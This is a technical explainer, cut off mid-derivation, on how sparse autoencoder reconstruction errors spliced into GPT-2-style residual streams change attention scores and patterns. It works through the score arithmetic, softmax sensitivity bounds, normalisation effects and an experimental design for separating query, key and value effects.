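# How sparse autoencoder reconstruction errors in the residual stream change transformer attention patterns

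## How does a head decide where to attend, and what does a sparse autoencoder replace?

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. For every token, the network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises it layer by layer. Attention layers pass information from one token's position to another's. Each attention layer contains several heads. For every position, each head computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one. These weights are the head's attention pattern.

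Researchers study the model's vectors with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate and much simpler network trained to rebuild a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They hope each direction stands for something a person can recognise. The rebuilt vector is close to the original but not equal to it, so when it replaces the original in the running model, later attention heads compute their patterns from slightly wrong inputs. How much the patterns change depends on the arithmetic inside a head and on where the error enters it.

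### From the residual stream to the attention pattern

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and its attention formulas. GPT-2 small is a convenient example for following them, since much SAE research uses it. The model has 12 layers, a vector of 768 numbers at each position and room for 1,024 tokens (Radford, Wu and colleagues, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). Each layer has 12 heads, for a total of 144, and each head works with 768/12 = 64 dimensions.

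The 768-number vector at a position is called the residual stream, a name from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). It is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of every layer so far. Each layer computes its output from the stream and adds it back. We write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$ just before a given attention layer.

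GPT-2 applies layer normalisation to this vector before passing it to the heads. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the 768 entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. The result is $u_i$. Every step except the division is a fixed linear map or the addition of a constant, and Elhage and colleagues merge these steps into the matrices that come next. The division can't be merged this way because the divisor depends on the vector itself, so changing $x_i$ may also change the scale of $u_i$.

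Each head then takes three linear readings of the normalised vector, a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q\,u_i, \qquad k_i = W_K\,u_i, \qquad v_i = W_V\,u_i .$$

The three matrices are learned, every head has its own set, and in GPT-2 small each has 64 rows and 768 columns. The query determines what position $i$ will match, the key determines which queries will match position $i$, and the value is the content that position $i$ passes on. (The formulas omit biases, which an extra input dimension fixed at one can absorb.)

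The attention score between a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ is their scaled dot product,

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad d = 64,$$

so the head divides by 8. Vaswani and colleagues explain the divisor with a small calculation. If the components of $q$ and $k$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, which at 64 dimensions means a standard deviation of 8. They suspected that scores of that size push the next step, the softmax, into a region where its gradients almost vanish and training stalls. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ brings the standard deviation back to 1.

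A language model that predicts the next token must not look ahead, so a causal mask sets $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity wherever $j$ comes after $i$. The softmax turns the remaining scores into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(s_{il})} .$$

Masked positions get a weight of exactly zero, and the other weights sum to 1. For example, if a query can attend to three positions with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights share one denominator, so each depends on every score in the row, and a position can lose attention even if its own score stays the same.

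With the pattern settled, the head averages the values and maps the average back to the size of the residual stream:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O\,r_i .$$

Here $W_O$ is a learned matrix with 768 rows and 64 columns, $r_i$ is the weighted average and $h_i$ is the head output. Vaswani and colleagues described the last step as joining the averages from all the heads end to end and multiplying the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this equals running each head separately and adding the outputs into the stream, so one can study a single head by itself.

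*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku receives "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and continues with "Sally". At the last token, certain heads have queries that match the key at the earlier "Sally". The match produces a high score, so the softmax gives that position a large weight. The heads then carry the value from that position to the last token, where it raises the probability of "Sally" as the next word.

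The head in this example performs two separate computations. Queries and keys determine where it takes information from, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it carries. Elhage and colleagues use this separation in a thought experiment. They run the model once and record every attention pattern, then run it again using the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. A pattern reused in this way is called a frozen pattern. With $A$ frozen, a head's output is a linear function of its normalised inputs, which makes it far easier to analyse.

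Freezing attention patterns hides why heads attend where they do. Anthropic's earlier attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another on a given prompt, relied on frozen patterns. On the Aunt Sally prompt, the graph showed a strong link from "Sally" to "Sally" but not why the heads had attended to that token. Kamath and colleagues concede that this omission made the graphs useless for many prompts, because the choice of where to attend was the most important part of the computation. Similarly, a researcher who holds the pattern fixed while swapping in an SAE reconstruction can't see any damage the SAE's error would do to the pattern.

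### What a sparse autoencoder does

SAEs are usually trained because a language model seems to represent more features than its vectors have dimensions. The features therefore have to overlap, which is called superposition. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) gives superposition as the likely reason single neurons are so hard to explain. An SAE represents each vector with a much longer list of candidate features, most of which are zero for any given token.

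In the standard form, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}} .$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ compares the activation $x$ with every entry in the dictionary. ReLU sets negative results to zero, which leaves a list $z$ of feature activations. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one dictionary direction, and a feature is one of these directions together with its activation on a given token. The decoder multiplies each column by its entry in $z$ and adds up the results. The vectors $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ are learned offsets, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction.

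Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 ,$$

the squared length of what the SAE missed plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction quality the researcher will give up for a shorter list of active features. The penalty has a side effect: it pulls every positive activation toward zero, including those that ought to be large. For that reason Gao and colleagues prefer a TopK encoder, which keeps the $k$ largest activations, zeroes the rest and needs no penalty. The loss is then the squared error alone, with $k$ as a hard limit on sparsity.

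Dictionary sizes vary widely. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) train TopK SAEs with four times as many features as the activation has dimensions (3,072 for GPT-2 small) and let 64 of them be active at once. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 131,072 features on the same model and up to 16 million on GPT-4.

Whatever the design, one identity always holds:

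$$x = \hat{x} + e .$$

The activation equals the SAE's reconstruction plus the reconstruction error $e$. Some of this error may remain however large the dictionary gets. When Gao and colleagues fitted curves to how the error falls as SAEs grow, the fits improved substantially after they added a constant term that does not shrink with SAE size. One explanation they offer is that activations contain structure, or noise, that a sparse sum of directions captures poorly.

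Two figures summarise the size of the error. Mean squared error (MSE) is the squared length of $e$ averaged over tokens. Its value depends on the scale of the activations, which differs between layers and models, so researchers usually divide by the variance to get the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2} .$$

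Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens and $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an SAE that always returned the mean would score 1. The normalised MSE that Gao and colleagues report uses the same comparison with the mean. Delisle and Tan report SAEs for GPT-2 that explain 99.6% of the variance, which is an FVU of 0.004.

Both figures are based on squared distances, which makes the error look small. An FVU of 0.004 means the error's root-mean-square length is about 6% of the activations' typical distance from their mean ($\sqrt{0.004} \approx 0.063$). Even the 6% figure can make the SAE look more accurate than it is, since a few extremely large activations may account for most of the variance in the FVU's denominator.

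The stage at which researchers compute the error also matters. Gao and colleagues subtract the average entry from each activation and scale the result to length 1 before passing it to the SAE, and they measure the error on that scaled version. Layer normalisation produces nearly the same vector, multiplied by $\sqrt{768}$ (about 27.7), before applying its learned weights and bias. Their figures therefore measure error in something close to a head's input. An MSE on raw activations gives more weight to tokens with long vectors, although normalisation removes that difference in length before any head computes a query.

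### Where the error enters a head

Splicing means running the model with an activation replaced by its SAE reconstruction. The model computes as usual up to the chosen layer, the SAE encodes and decodes the activation $x$ there, and the later layers use the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead. Researchers splice because an SAE can have a small reconstruction error and still lose information the model uses. When Gao and colleagues spliced their 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Delisle and Tan call the loss of prediction quality the splice cost. Both measurements are taken at the model's output, so neither shows which heads went wrong earlier in the network.

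Suppose the splice falls between the sixth and seventh layers of GPT-2 small. The next thing to happen to $\hat{x}_i$ is the seventh layer's normalisation, which turns it into some vector $\hat{u}_i$ instead of $u_i$. Let $\delta_i = u_i - \hat{u}_i$ be the error as the heads receive it. Every head in the layer then computes

$$\hat{q}_i = q_i - W_Q\,\delta_i, \qquad \hat{k}_i = k_i - W_K\,\delta_i, \qquad \hat{v}_i = v_i - W_V\,\delta_i .$$

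One error $\delta_i$ thus enters each head through three matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, which makes 36 projections of the same error across the layer's 12 heads. Because these matrices depend on different parts of the 768-dimensional space, the error may greatly change one head's keys and barely change its values, or do the reverse in another head.

Liu and Deng apply the same geometry to features by passing a feature's decoder direction through the next layer's normalisation and then through a head's query and key matrices. This shows how an active feature changes which keys its position's query matches, and how strongly later queries match its position's key. A feature can have a large effect on attention this way without aligning with any recognisable word. By the same reasoning, when the SAE omits a feature, the queries and keys lose that feature's contribution.

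The errors also add up across positions. When a reconstruction replaces the residual stream at every token, the hundredth token's attention pattern depends on one faulty query and a hundred faulty keys, and its head output also depends on a hundred faulty values. The errors persist across layers too, because the residual stream is a running sum and any error the splice introduces stays there unless a later layer cancels it. If the splice comes after the sixth layer, all 72 downstream heads read a stream that began from $\hat{x}$.

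GPT-2 adds information about each token's position to the residual stream, so the SAE must reconstruct that information too. Many newer models instead use rotary embeddings, which make the query and key readings depend on position directly. Kamath and colleagues note that scores in these models reflect positional information that the residual stream does not contain. A splice therefore cannot corrupt that part of the score.

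Some SAEs act at a different point in the layer, after the softmax. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one for each layer of GPT-2 small on the concatenated weighted averages $r_i$ of all 12 heads. They chose this point, just before the output matrix, because each dictionary direction then splits into 12 slices of 64 numbers, and the length of a slice indicates how much its head contributes to the feature. The SAE's error cannot change that layer's own attention patterns, which the softmax has already computed. It does change what the layer writes into the residual stream, so it can shift the patterns in later layers, whose queries and keys are computed from that stream.

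An attention-output SAE also replaces less of the residual stream than a residual-stream SAE does. It reconstructs one layer's attention output and leaves the rest of the stream intact, whereas a residual-stream SAE reconstructs the sum of everything the model has computed so far at that position. A good score for an attention-output SAE is therefore poor evidence that splicing in a residual-stream SAE will leave attention patterns unchanged.

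Kamath and colleagues trained an SAE on the residual stream at each layer because this gave lower reconstruction error overall than the alternatives they considered. Those alternatives included SAEs on attention outputs combined with replacements for the layers in between. With these methods, error built up in the residual stream from layer to layer and came to dominate the explanations. Residual-stream SAEs still leave some error, which feeds directly into the next layer's queries and keys.

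A splice therefore gives every downstream head two attention patterns for the same text, $A$ computed from the original activations and $\hat{A}$ computed from the reconstructions. The SAE's training loss includes neither pattern, nor any of the matrices used to compute them. How much does $\hat{A}$ differ from $A$?

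## How does a small error become a large change in attention weights?

A reconstruction error passes through the dot products that produce the attention scores, then through the softmax that turns those scores into attention weights. The dot products can magnify the error many times over, but the softmax always shrinks it by at least half, by the usual measures of distance.

### The change in a score

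The splice gives the head a query $\hat{q}_i = q_i - W_Q\delta_i$ and keys $\hat{k}_j = k_j - W_K\delta_j$. Putting these into the score formula and multiplying out gives the change in the score, $\Delta s_{ij} = \hat{s}_{ij} - s_{ij}$:

$$\Delta s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\Big[-(W_Q\delta_i)\cdot k_j \;-\; q_i\cdot(W_K\delta_j) \;+\; (W_Q\delta_i)\cdot(W_K\delta_j)\Big].$$

The bracket contains a query-error term, a key-error term and the product of the two errors. The formula is exact for errors of any size because a score is linear in the query and linear in the key. The product term usually matters least. If the query error is 5% as long as the query, the product term is at most 5% of the key-error term's largest possible value. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent split with two terms, which adds the product to the key-error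 term and so multiplies the change in the key by the already altered query.

The key-error term depends on direction as well as length. Moving $W_K$ to the other side of the dot product shows how:

$$\frac{q_i\cdot W_K\delta_j}{\sqrt{d}} = g_i\cdot\delta_j, \qquad g_i = \frac{W_K^\top q_i}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

The vector $g_i$ has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, like the normalised input. Leaving biases aside, the original score is $g_i\cdot u_j$, so a position scores highly when its vector extends far along $g_i$. An error along $g_i$ changes the score by the error's length times $\lVert g_i\rVert$, while an error at right angles to $g_i$ leaves the key-error term at zero. The score gain, $\lVert g_i\rVert$, is the largest change in score that a unit of key-side error can cause for a given query and head. Computing it takes one matrix-vector product.

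Each key has its own error, but all the scores in a row share the same query error. If that error shortens the query by 10% without changing its direction, every score in the row shrinks by 10%. Scores of 4 and 2 become 3.6 and 1.8, and the attention weights become slightly more even.

### From score changes to new weights

The softmax exponentiates scores, so adding $\Delta s_{ij}$ to a score multiplies the corresponding weight by $e^{\Delta s_{ij}}$ before the row is rescaled to sum to 1:

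$$\hat{A}_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}\,e^{\Delta s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l\le i} A_{il}\,e^{\Delta s_{il}}} .$$

Huang, Chlon and colleagues (2026), in *Exact finite attention responses from RoPE derivatives*, use this update to work out what a head would do after an edit to its keys, without running the model again. It needs only the old weights and the score changes. For small changes it reduces to the first-order form

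$$\hat{A}_{ij} - A_{ij} \approx A_{ij}\Big(\Delta s_{ij} - \sum_{l\le i} A_{il}\,\Delta s_{il}\Big).$$

A position gains weight when its score rises by more than the attention-weighted average score change in its row, and the gain is proportional to the weight it already has.

Huang and colleagues derive an identity that relates the error of the first-order estimate to the KL divergence from $A$ to $\hat{A}$, a measure in nats of how far one probability distribution is from another. It follows that the estimate's error in any attention weight is at most this divergence. For small changes, the divergence is about half the attention-weighted variance of the score changes. The estimate is therefore safe when the score changes have a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives a divergence of about 0.005, but not when the standard deviation is 1.

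If every score in a row changes by the same amount $c$, the factor $e^c$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The pattern therefore changes only when scores in the row change by different amounts. If an SAE makes the same error at every token, $g_i\cdot\delta_j$ is the same for all keys, so the key-error term does not affect the pattern of a GPT-2-style head. The query error affects the pattern only through differences between keys. A head with nearly identical keys will keep its pattern under a large query error, but a head with widely spread keys may not. The average size of the score changes is therefore a poor measure of how much the pattern changes.

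### The softmax is not the amplifier

The softmax does not amplify small errors in the attention scores, even though it contains an exponential. The weight $A_{ij}$ changes with its own score at the rate $A_{ij}(1-A_{ij})$, which is at most 1/4 and reaches that value only when the weight is 1/2. It changes with the score of another position $l$ at the rate $-A_{ij}A_{il}$, which is also at most 1/4 in size.

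The change in a whole row of attention weights can be bounded with the softmax's Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between the change in a function's output and the change in its input. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that this constant is 1/2, whether one measures changes by Euclidean length, by the sum of absolute changes or by the largest single change. Most earlier work had assumed a constant of 1. Under the last measure, no weight can change by more than half the largest score change, however long the context. Subtracting the same amount from every score does not affect the weights, so one can subtract the midpoint of the highest and lowest score changes from all of them. This gives a tighter bound, in which no weight can change by more than a quarter of the difference between the highest and lowest score changes in its row.

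Some real attention rows come very close to the limit. Nair took attention scores from GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B on 100 prompts from each of two datasets and added small random perturbations. On one dataset, the largest ratio of output change to input change was 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B. Both figures are maxima over many heads, layers and tokens, so they show that highly sensitive rows exist but not how common they are.

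What makes a row sensitive is close competition for first place. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, show that, for a row whose two largest weights are $a_1$ and $a_2$, the local Lipschitz constant in Euclidean distance is at most

$$a_1(1 - a_1 + a_2).$$

This expression reaches 1/2 when two positions each hold half the weight. It drops to about 0.02 when two positions hold 0.99 and 0.01, and to 0.001 when a thousand positions share the weight equally. In a vision transformer, Yudin and colleagues found that the expression overestimated the true local constant by 3.5% on average, compared with 85% for a bound based on the largest weight alone. The two largest weights therefore seem to account for nearly all of the softmax's local sensitivity, at least in that model.

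A local constant describes only very small changes in the scores. When attention is concentrated on one key, larger changes can still have little effect if the score gap is wide enough. With two keys, the weight on the higher-scoring key depends only on the gap between their scores. If the gap is 10, that key's weight is 0.99995, and lowering its score by 3 relative to the other key still leaves a weight of 0.999. If the gap is 5, the same change lowers the weight from 0.993 to 0.88. If the gap is 2, it lowers the weight from 0.88 to 0.27, and the other key then has the larger weight.

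The bounds also concern absolute changes in weight, and relative changes can be far larger. If a position has a weight of 0.001 and its score rises by 3 while the other scores stay the same, its weight grows about twentyfold, to 0.02, but only about 2% of the head's attention has moved. Small changes at many such positions can add up. Suppose one key has a weight of 0.8 and 200 others have 0.001 each. If the scores of all 200 rise by 2, the largest weight drops to 0.35. Even errors that average to zero can increase the small keys' combined weight, because the exponential rises more for an increase in score than it falls for an equal decrease. Independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 on the scores of the 200 small keys would multiply their combined share before rescaling by about 1.65 and cut the largest weight from 0.80 to about 0.71.

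### A worked example with two keys

A calculation with round numbers shows where the leverage comes from. All the figures in it are illustrative; none comes from a real splice.

In a model of width 768, layer normalisation produces vectors of length $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$ before its learned weights act. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) measured this mean length in a randomly initialised GPT-2. The paper also found lengths of about 15.5 and 21.5 in two pretrained BERT models of the same width, so training can change the length.

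Let the score gain be 1, and let the query be exact, so that only the keys carry errors. The query can attend to two positions, with scores of 4 and 2, so their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The SAE now makes an error of length 1.5 at each position. That is 0.29% of the squared length of the input, and it turns the vector by about 3 degrees. The effect on the pattern depends on which way the errors point:

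| Errors on the two keys | First score | Second score | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Along $g_i$, lowering both scores | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Along $g_i$, in opposite directions | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| In random directions (typical size of change) | 4 ± 0.05 | 2 ± 0.05 | 0.88 ± 0.008 | 0.12 ± 0.008 |

The last three rows have the same squared error, but the head's attention switches to the other token in only one of them. In the other two, it changes little or not at all.

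The difference between aligned and random errors comes from the number of dimensions. The squared components of a unit vector sum to 1, so for a random direction in 768 dimensions the squared components average 1/768, and a typical component has size $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 1/28. A random error of length 1.5 therefore has a component of only about 0.054 along $g_i$, while an aligned error of the same length has a component of 1.5, which is about 28 times as large. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the factor would be 64.

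The difference grows further between the scores and the weights. The two errors have opposite signs, so they change the gap between the scores by $1.5 + 1.5 = 3$. Independent random errors combine as the root of the sum of squares, which gives about 0.08, so the change in the gap is about 39 times as large as random errors would cause. The softmax increases this ratio because its slope rises from 0.105 at the starting weights to 0.25 when the two scores are equal. The first-order form, which keeps the starting slope throughout, predicts that the first weight will fall by 0.31, but it actually falls by 0.61. That is about 76 times the 0.008 change that random errors typically cause.

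Why can a 3-degree turn do this? With a gain of 1, an input of length 27.7 could score anything from −27.7 to 27.7, and these two keys are only 2 apart. The error is about 5% of the vector's length but 75% of the gap. In general, opposed errors along $g_i$ bring two keys level when

$$\lVert g_i\rVert\,\big(\lVert\delta_1\rVert + \lVert\delta_2\rVert\big) = s_{i1} - s_{i2} .$$

In the example, this takes an error of length 1 on each key, or 0.13% of the squared length. Whether an error is large enough therefore depends on the score gap divided by the gain, not on the length of the input vector.

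A higher gain does not necessarily make a head more fragile, because it may also widen the gap between the scores. If the query were twice as long, the gain would be 2 and the scores would be 8 and 4. The opposed errors would still reverse the order, taking the first weight from 0.98 to 0.12. Random errors would move it by about 0.003, less than before, because the pattern is more concentrated to begin with. Castin and colleagues prove that as the input vectors grow longer, and the scores grow with them, almost every pattern collapses onto a single position per query and the effect of very small errors on the pattern vanishes. They regard this limit as an oversimplified model of real heads, whose attention usually covers several positions.

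Experiments by Zou and colleagues suggest that alignment matters in real heads as well as in arithmetic, though they used deliberate interventions and no SAEs. The researchers added a concept vector to the residual stream at one of ten token positions in Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and asked each model which position they had altered. The models located some concepts much better than others. To find out why, the researchers looked at 32 heads in each model that influence whether it reports any change, and measured the size of the key changes separately from how well the query aligned with them.

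For the well-located concepts, the main component of the key change was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large, depending on the model, but its projection onto the query was 1.20 to 1.80 times as large, and the score change at the relevant position was 1.76 to 5.31 times as large. When Zou and colleagues injected random vectors of the same length, the models located them less often than the 10% expected from guessing. The comparison between concepts is a correlation, and an injection at one position differs from an SAE error at every position. Still, the comparison shows that perturbations of similar size can produce quite different score changes in trained heads.

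### What normalisation limits

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant, meaning that no finite constant bounds how much it can amplify a small change if inputs can be arbitrarily large. In a one-dimensional example, let three positions have inputs 0, $L$ and $-L$, and let a score be the product of two inputs times a constant $a$. The query at the first position is 0, so all its scores are 0 and it gives each position a third of its attention. If that input changes from 0 to a tiny $\varepsilon$, the scores of the other two positions become $a\varepsilon L$ and $-a\varepsilon L$, and the weight on $L$ rises by about $a\varepsilon L/3$. The increase per unit of $\varepsilon$ is about $aL/3$, which grows without limit as $L$ grows. The spread of the inputs affects the head's output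 twice, once through the scores and once through the values, which is why the proof by Kim and colleagues depends on the variance of the inputs.

Layer normalisation rules out arbitrarily large $L$, because it places every vector on a fixed ellipsoid, whose shape depends only on the learned weights and bias. A finite constant then exists, but Kim and colleagues warn that it may be too large to be of any use. Castin and colleagues give an explicit bound for attention with a causal mask. For $n$ inputs of length at most $R$, the Lipschitz constant of a head is at most

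$$\sqrt{3}\,\lVert W_V\rVert\,\sqrt{\lVert M\rVert^2R^4(n+1) + n}\,, \qquad M = \frac{W_K^\top W_Q}{\sqrt{d}} ,$$

where the norm of a matrix is the most by which it can stretch a vector. With $R = 27.7$, $R^2$ is 768, so even a modest $M$ allows a large constant. The bound also grows roughly as the square root of the context length. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes the same dependence on sequence length and input size across the bounds in the literature.

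Bounds of this kind cover the worst possible inputs and errors, and ordinary text amplifies errors less. On BERT models processing text from *Alice in Wonderland*, Castin and colleagues found that the local constant grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$, and they had to construct special inputs to obtain the $\sqrt{n}$ rate. But in pretrained GPT-2, the local constant sometimes grew faster than $\sqrt{n}$, apparently because longer texts also had longer vectors after normalisation. All these constants describe the head output, which includes errors in the values, so they don't measure changes in the attention pattern alone.

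A bound on attention as a whole may not show why it is large. Yudin and colleagues separate the pattern's contribution into four factors: the stretch of the value matrix, the stretch of the combined query-key matrix, the square of the size of the input matrix, and the softmax's local constant. The softmax factor can never exceed 1/2. The other factors have no universal limit, and they determine how strongly a head turns differences between inputs into differences between scores.

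Normalisation also reshapes the error before any head receives it. Kim and colleagues work out the derivative of layer normalisation. In the notation used here, with $\sigma_i$ for the standard deviation of the entries of $x_i$, $\gamma$ for the learned weights and $e_i$ for the SAE's raw error, it gives for small errors

$$\delta_i \approx \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\gamma\odot\big(e_i - \text{its mean} - \text{its component along the centred } x_i\big),$$

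where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The subtracted component is harmless because it only lengthens or shortens the vector, and the normalisation undoes that. The rest of the error is divided by $\sigma_i$, so a raw error of a given length has twice the effect at a token whose vector has half the spread. RMSNorm, a simpler method common in recent models, skips the subtraction of the mean but otherwise acts the same way.

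### Rotary embeddings and normalised queries and keys

The derivation so far fits GPT-2, where a head compares a query with every key in the same way. Models with rotary embeddings first turn each query and key through angles that depend on their positions. With $R_p$ for the rotation at position $p$, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(R_i q_i)\cdot(R_j k_j)}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

Rotary position embeddings rotate queries and keys, which doesn't change the length of any error. The expansion into query-error, key-error and product terms still holds with the rotated vectors, and the softmax update stays the same. But the rotation changes the direction along which a key error affects the score to $W_K^\top R_j^\top R_i q_i/\sqrt{d}$. For a given query, this direction, and possibly the score gain, varies with the distance between the two tokens.

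Rotary embeddings weaken the cancellation of shared errors. In GPT-2, an identical error at every key shifts all of a query's scores equally, so the softmax cancels it. Under rotary embeddings, the same error generally changes the scores by different amounts at different distances, so the softmax cancels only part of its effect. How much remains depends on which pairs of dimensions contain the error, since each pair rotates at its own speed. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Huang and colleagues report that moving a key by 16 positions turns the fastest pair by 16 radians, more than two full circles, while the slowest group of pairs turns by at most about 0.0015 radians. An error confined to the slow pairs would still cancel almost completely over short distances, whereas one in the fast pairs could push neighbouring tokens' scores in opposite directions.

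Some models also normalise the queries and keys themselves. In the version that Nair analyses, the score is $\tau\cos\theta_{ij}$, where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the query and the key and $\tau$ is a constant. An error that only changes the length of a query or key then has no effect, and every score stays between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. Nair uses the 1/2 constant to tighten an existing Lipschitz bound for this kind of attention, but the tightened bound still grows with $\tau$ and with the length of the context.

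Attention scores are still sensitive to angles after the normalisation. Suppose $\tau$ is 8 and $W_K$ keeps 64 of the 768 dimensions at their original scale. If the input's length is spread evenly over its dimensions, the key has length $27.7\times\sqrt{64/768} = 8$. If the error of length 1.5 from the worked example lies wholly within those 64 dimensions, it turns the full input by only 3 degrees but can turn the key by about 11. When the key starts out nearly at right angles to the query, this turn changes its score by about 1.5, the same as without the normalisation.

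## How is the change measured when a reconstruction is spliced in?

The experiment runs one model twice on the same text, first with its original residual stream and then with the SAE's reconstruction in its place, and compares what each attention head does. Most of the method comes from three 2026 studies. Zou and colleagues added concept vectors to the residual stream, Huang and colleagues edited keys and values, and Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed parts of GPT-2. None of them spliced SAE reconstructions into attention inputs, so their results come from other kinds of disturbance.

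### Two runs on the same text

For the earlier splice between the sixth and seventh layers of GPT-2 small, a researcher runs the model twice. In the first run, the researcher leaves the model unchanged and records $x_i$ at every token, along with the queries, keys, values, attention patterns and outputs of the seventh layer's 12 heads. In the second run, the seventh layer receives the reconstructions $\hat{x}_i$ instead, and the researcher records the same quantities. The open-source library TransformerLens has a named access point for each quantity, where a researcher can read or overwrite it as the model runs.

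The reconstruction should be spliced in before layer normalisation. Liu and Deng normalise a feature's contribution separately when they trace its effect on attention, and they note that this is only an approximation because the model normalises the whole vector at once. Splicing avoids the approximation if the SAE reconstructs the full vector and the model then normalises it.

An easy way to test the code is to add the error back to the reconstruction and splice in the sum. Because $\hat{x}_i + e_i = x_i$, this should reproduce the first run up to rounding, and any larger difference means the code has a bug.

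### Separating queries, keys and values

The two runs give every head an original and a reconstructed version of its queries, keys and values. By mixing them, a researcher can find out which reading of the error does the damage:

| Arm | Queries | Keys | Values | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | reconstructed | original | original | recomputed |
| Keys only | original | reconstructed | original | recomputed |
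| Values only | original | original | reconstructed | same as original |
| All three | reconstructed | reconstructed | reconstructed | recomputed |
| All three, frozen pattern | reconstructed | reconstructed | reconstructed | held at original |

The arms that reconstruct a single reading change only the heads' inputs and leave the residual stream intact. A setting in TransformerLens' *HookedTransformerConfig* makes this easier by computing each head's input separately, but it uses more memory. To reconstruct all three readings, the researcher can either change only the heads' inputs or put $\hat{x}_i$ into the residual stream, where it also reaches every later layer.

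The values-only arm and the frozen-pattern arm must give identical head outputs at the seventh layer, because a head with a frozen pattern does not use its queries and keys. Freezing adds information once the reconstruction is in the residual stream, because any difference between the model's predictions with and without the frozen patterns then comes only from the changes in the seventh layer's patterns. Freezing all 72 heads from the seventh layer onward extends the comparison to patterns that change in later layers.

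Zou and colleagues separated queries from keys by subtraction. They started from the run with the injected concept vector and removed from the attention scores either the part due to changed keys or the part due to changed queries. They then measured the KL divergence from the injected run's pattern to the pattern that remained, at the last token of the prompt, in 32 heads per model. For the concepts that the models located well, the results in nats were:

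| Model | Key part removed | Query part removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.158 | 0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.398 | 0.121 |

Across all models and both groups of concepts, removing the key part changed the attention pattern 3.1 to 7.1 times as much as removing the query part. The score changes from the two parts were similar in size, with those from the query 0.63 to 1.63 times as large as those from the keys. But the query's changes were spread thinly over about 84 to 93 positions, so they moved little attention. Measuring only the size of the score changes would have missed this difference. The 3.1 to 7.1 ratio may not apply to SAEs, which make errors at every token.

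Their key part also contains the product term, which was not negligible in Gemma, where the query changed by about 26% of its original length. The keys-only arm in the first table uses the original query, so it excludes the product. Subtracting the score changes of the queries-only and keys-only arms from those of the full splice isolates the product.

A researcher must also choose between splicing at one position and at all of them. When the reconstruction is spliced in at one position, earlier rows of the attention pattern do not change because of the causal mask. In each later row, only one key is wrong, so only one score changes, and all the other weights are scaled by the same factor. Single-position splices show which token's error matters to a head, but only a full splice shows what happens when the reconstruction replaces the stream, because the single-position effects do not add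 up to the full effect. For example, if the SAE made the same error at every key, each single splice could change attention, but the key errors would cancel in a full splice in a GPT-2-style head.

### Splitting the change in the head's output

A changed pattern matters to the rest of the model only through the head output. Write $\Delta A_{ij} = \hat{A}_{ij} - A_{ij}$ for the change in a weight and $\Delta v_j = \hat{v}_j - v_j$ for the change in a value. Substituting $\hat{A} = A + \Delta A$ and $\hat{v} = v + \Delta v$ into the weighted average and multiplying out gives

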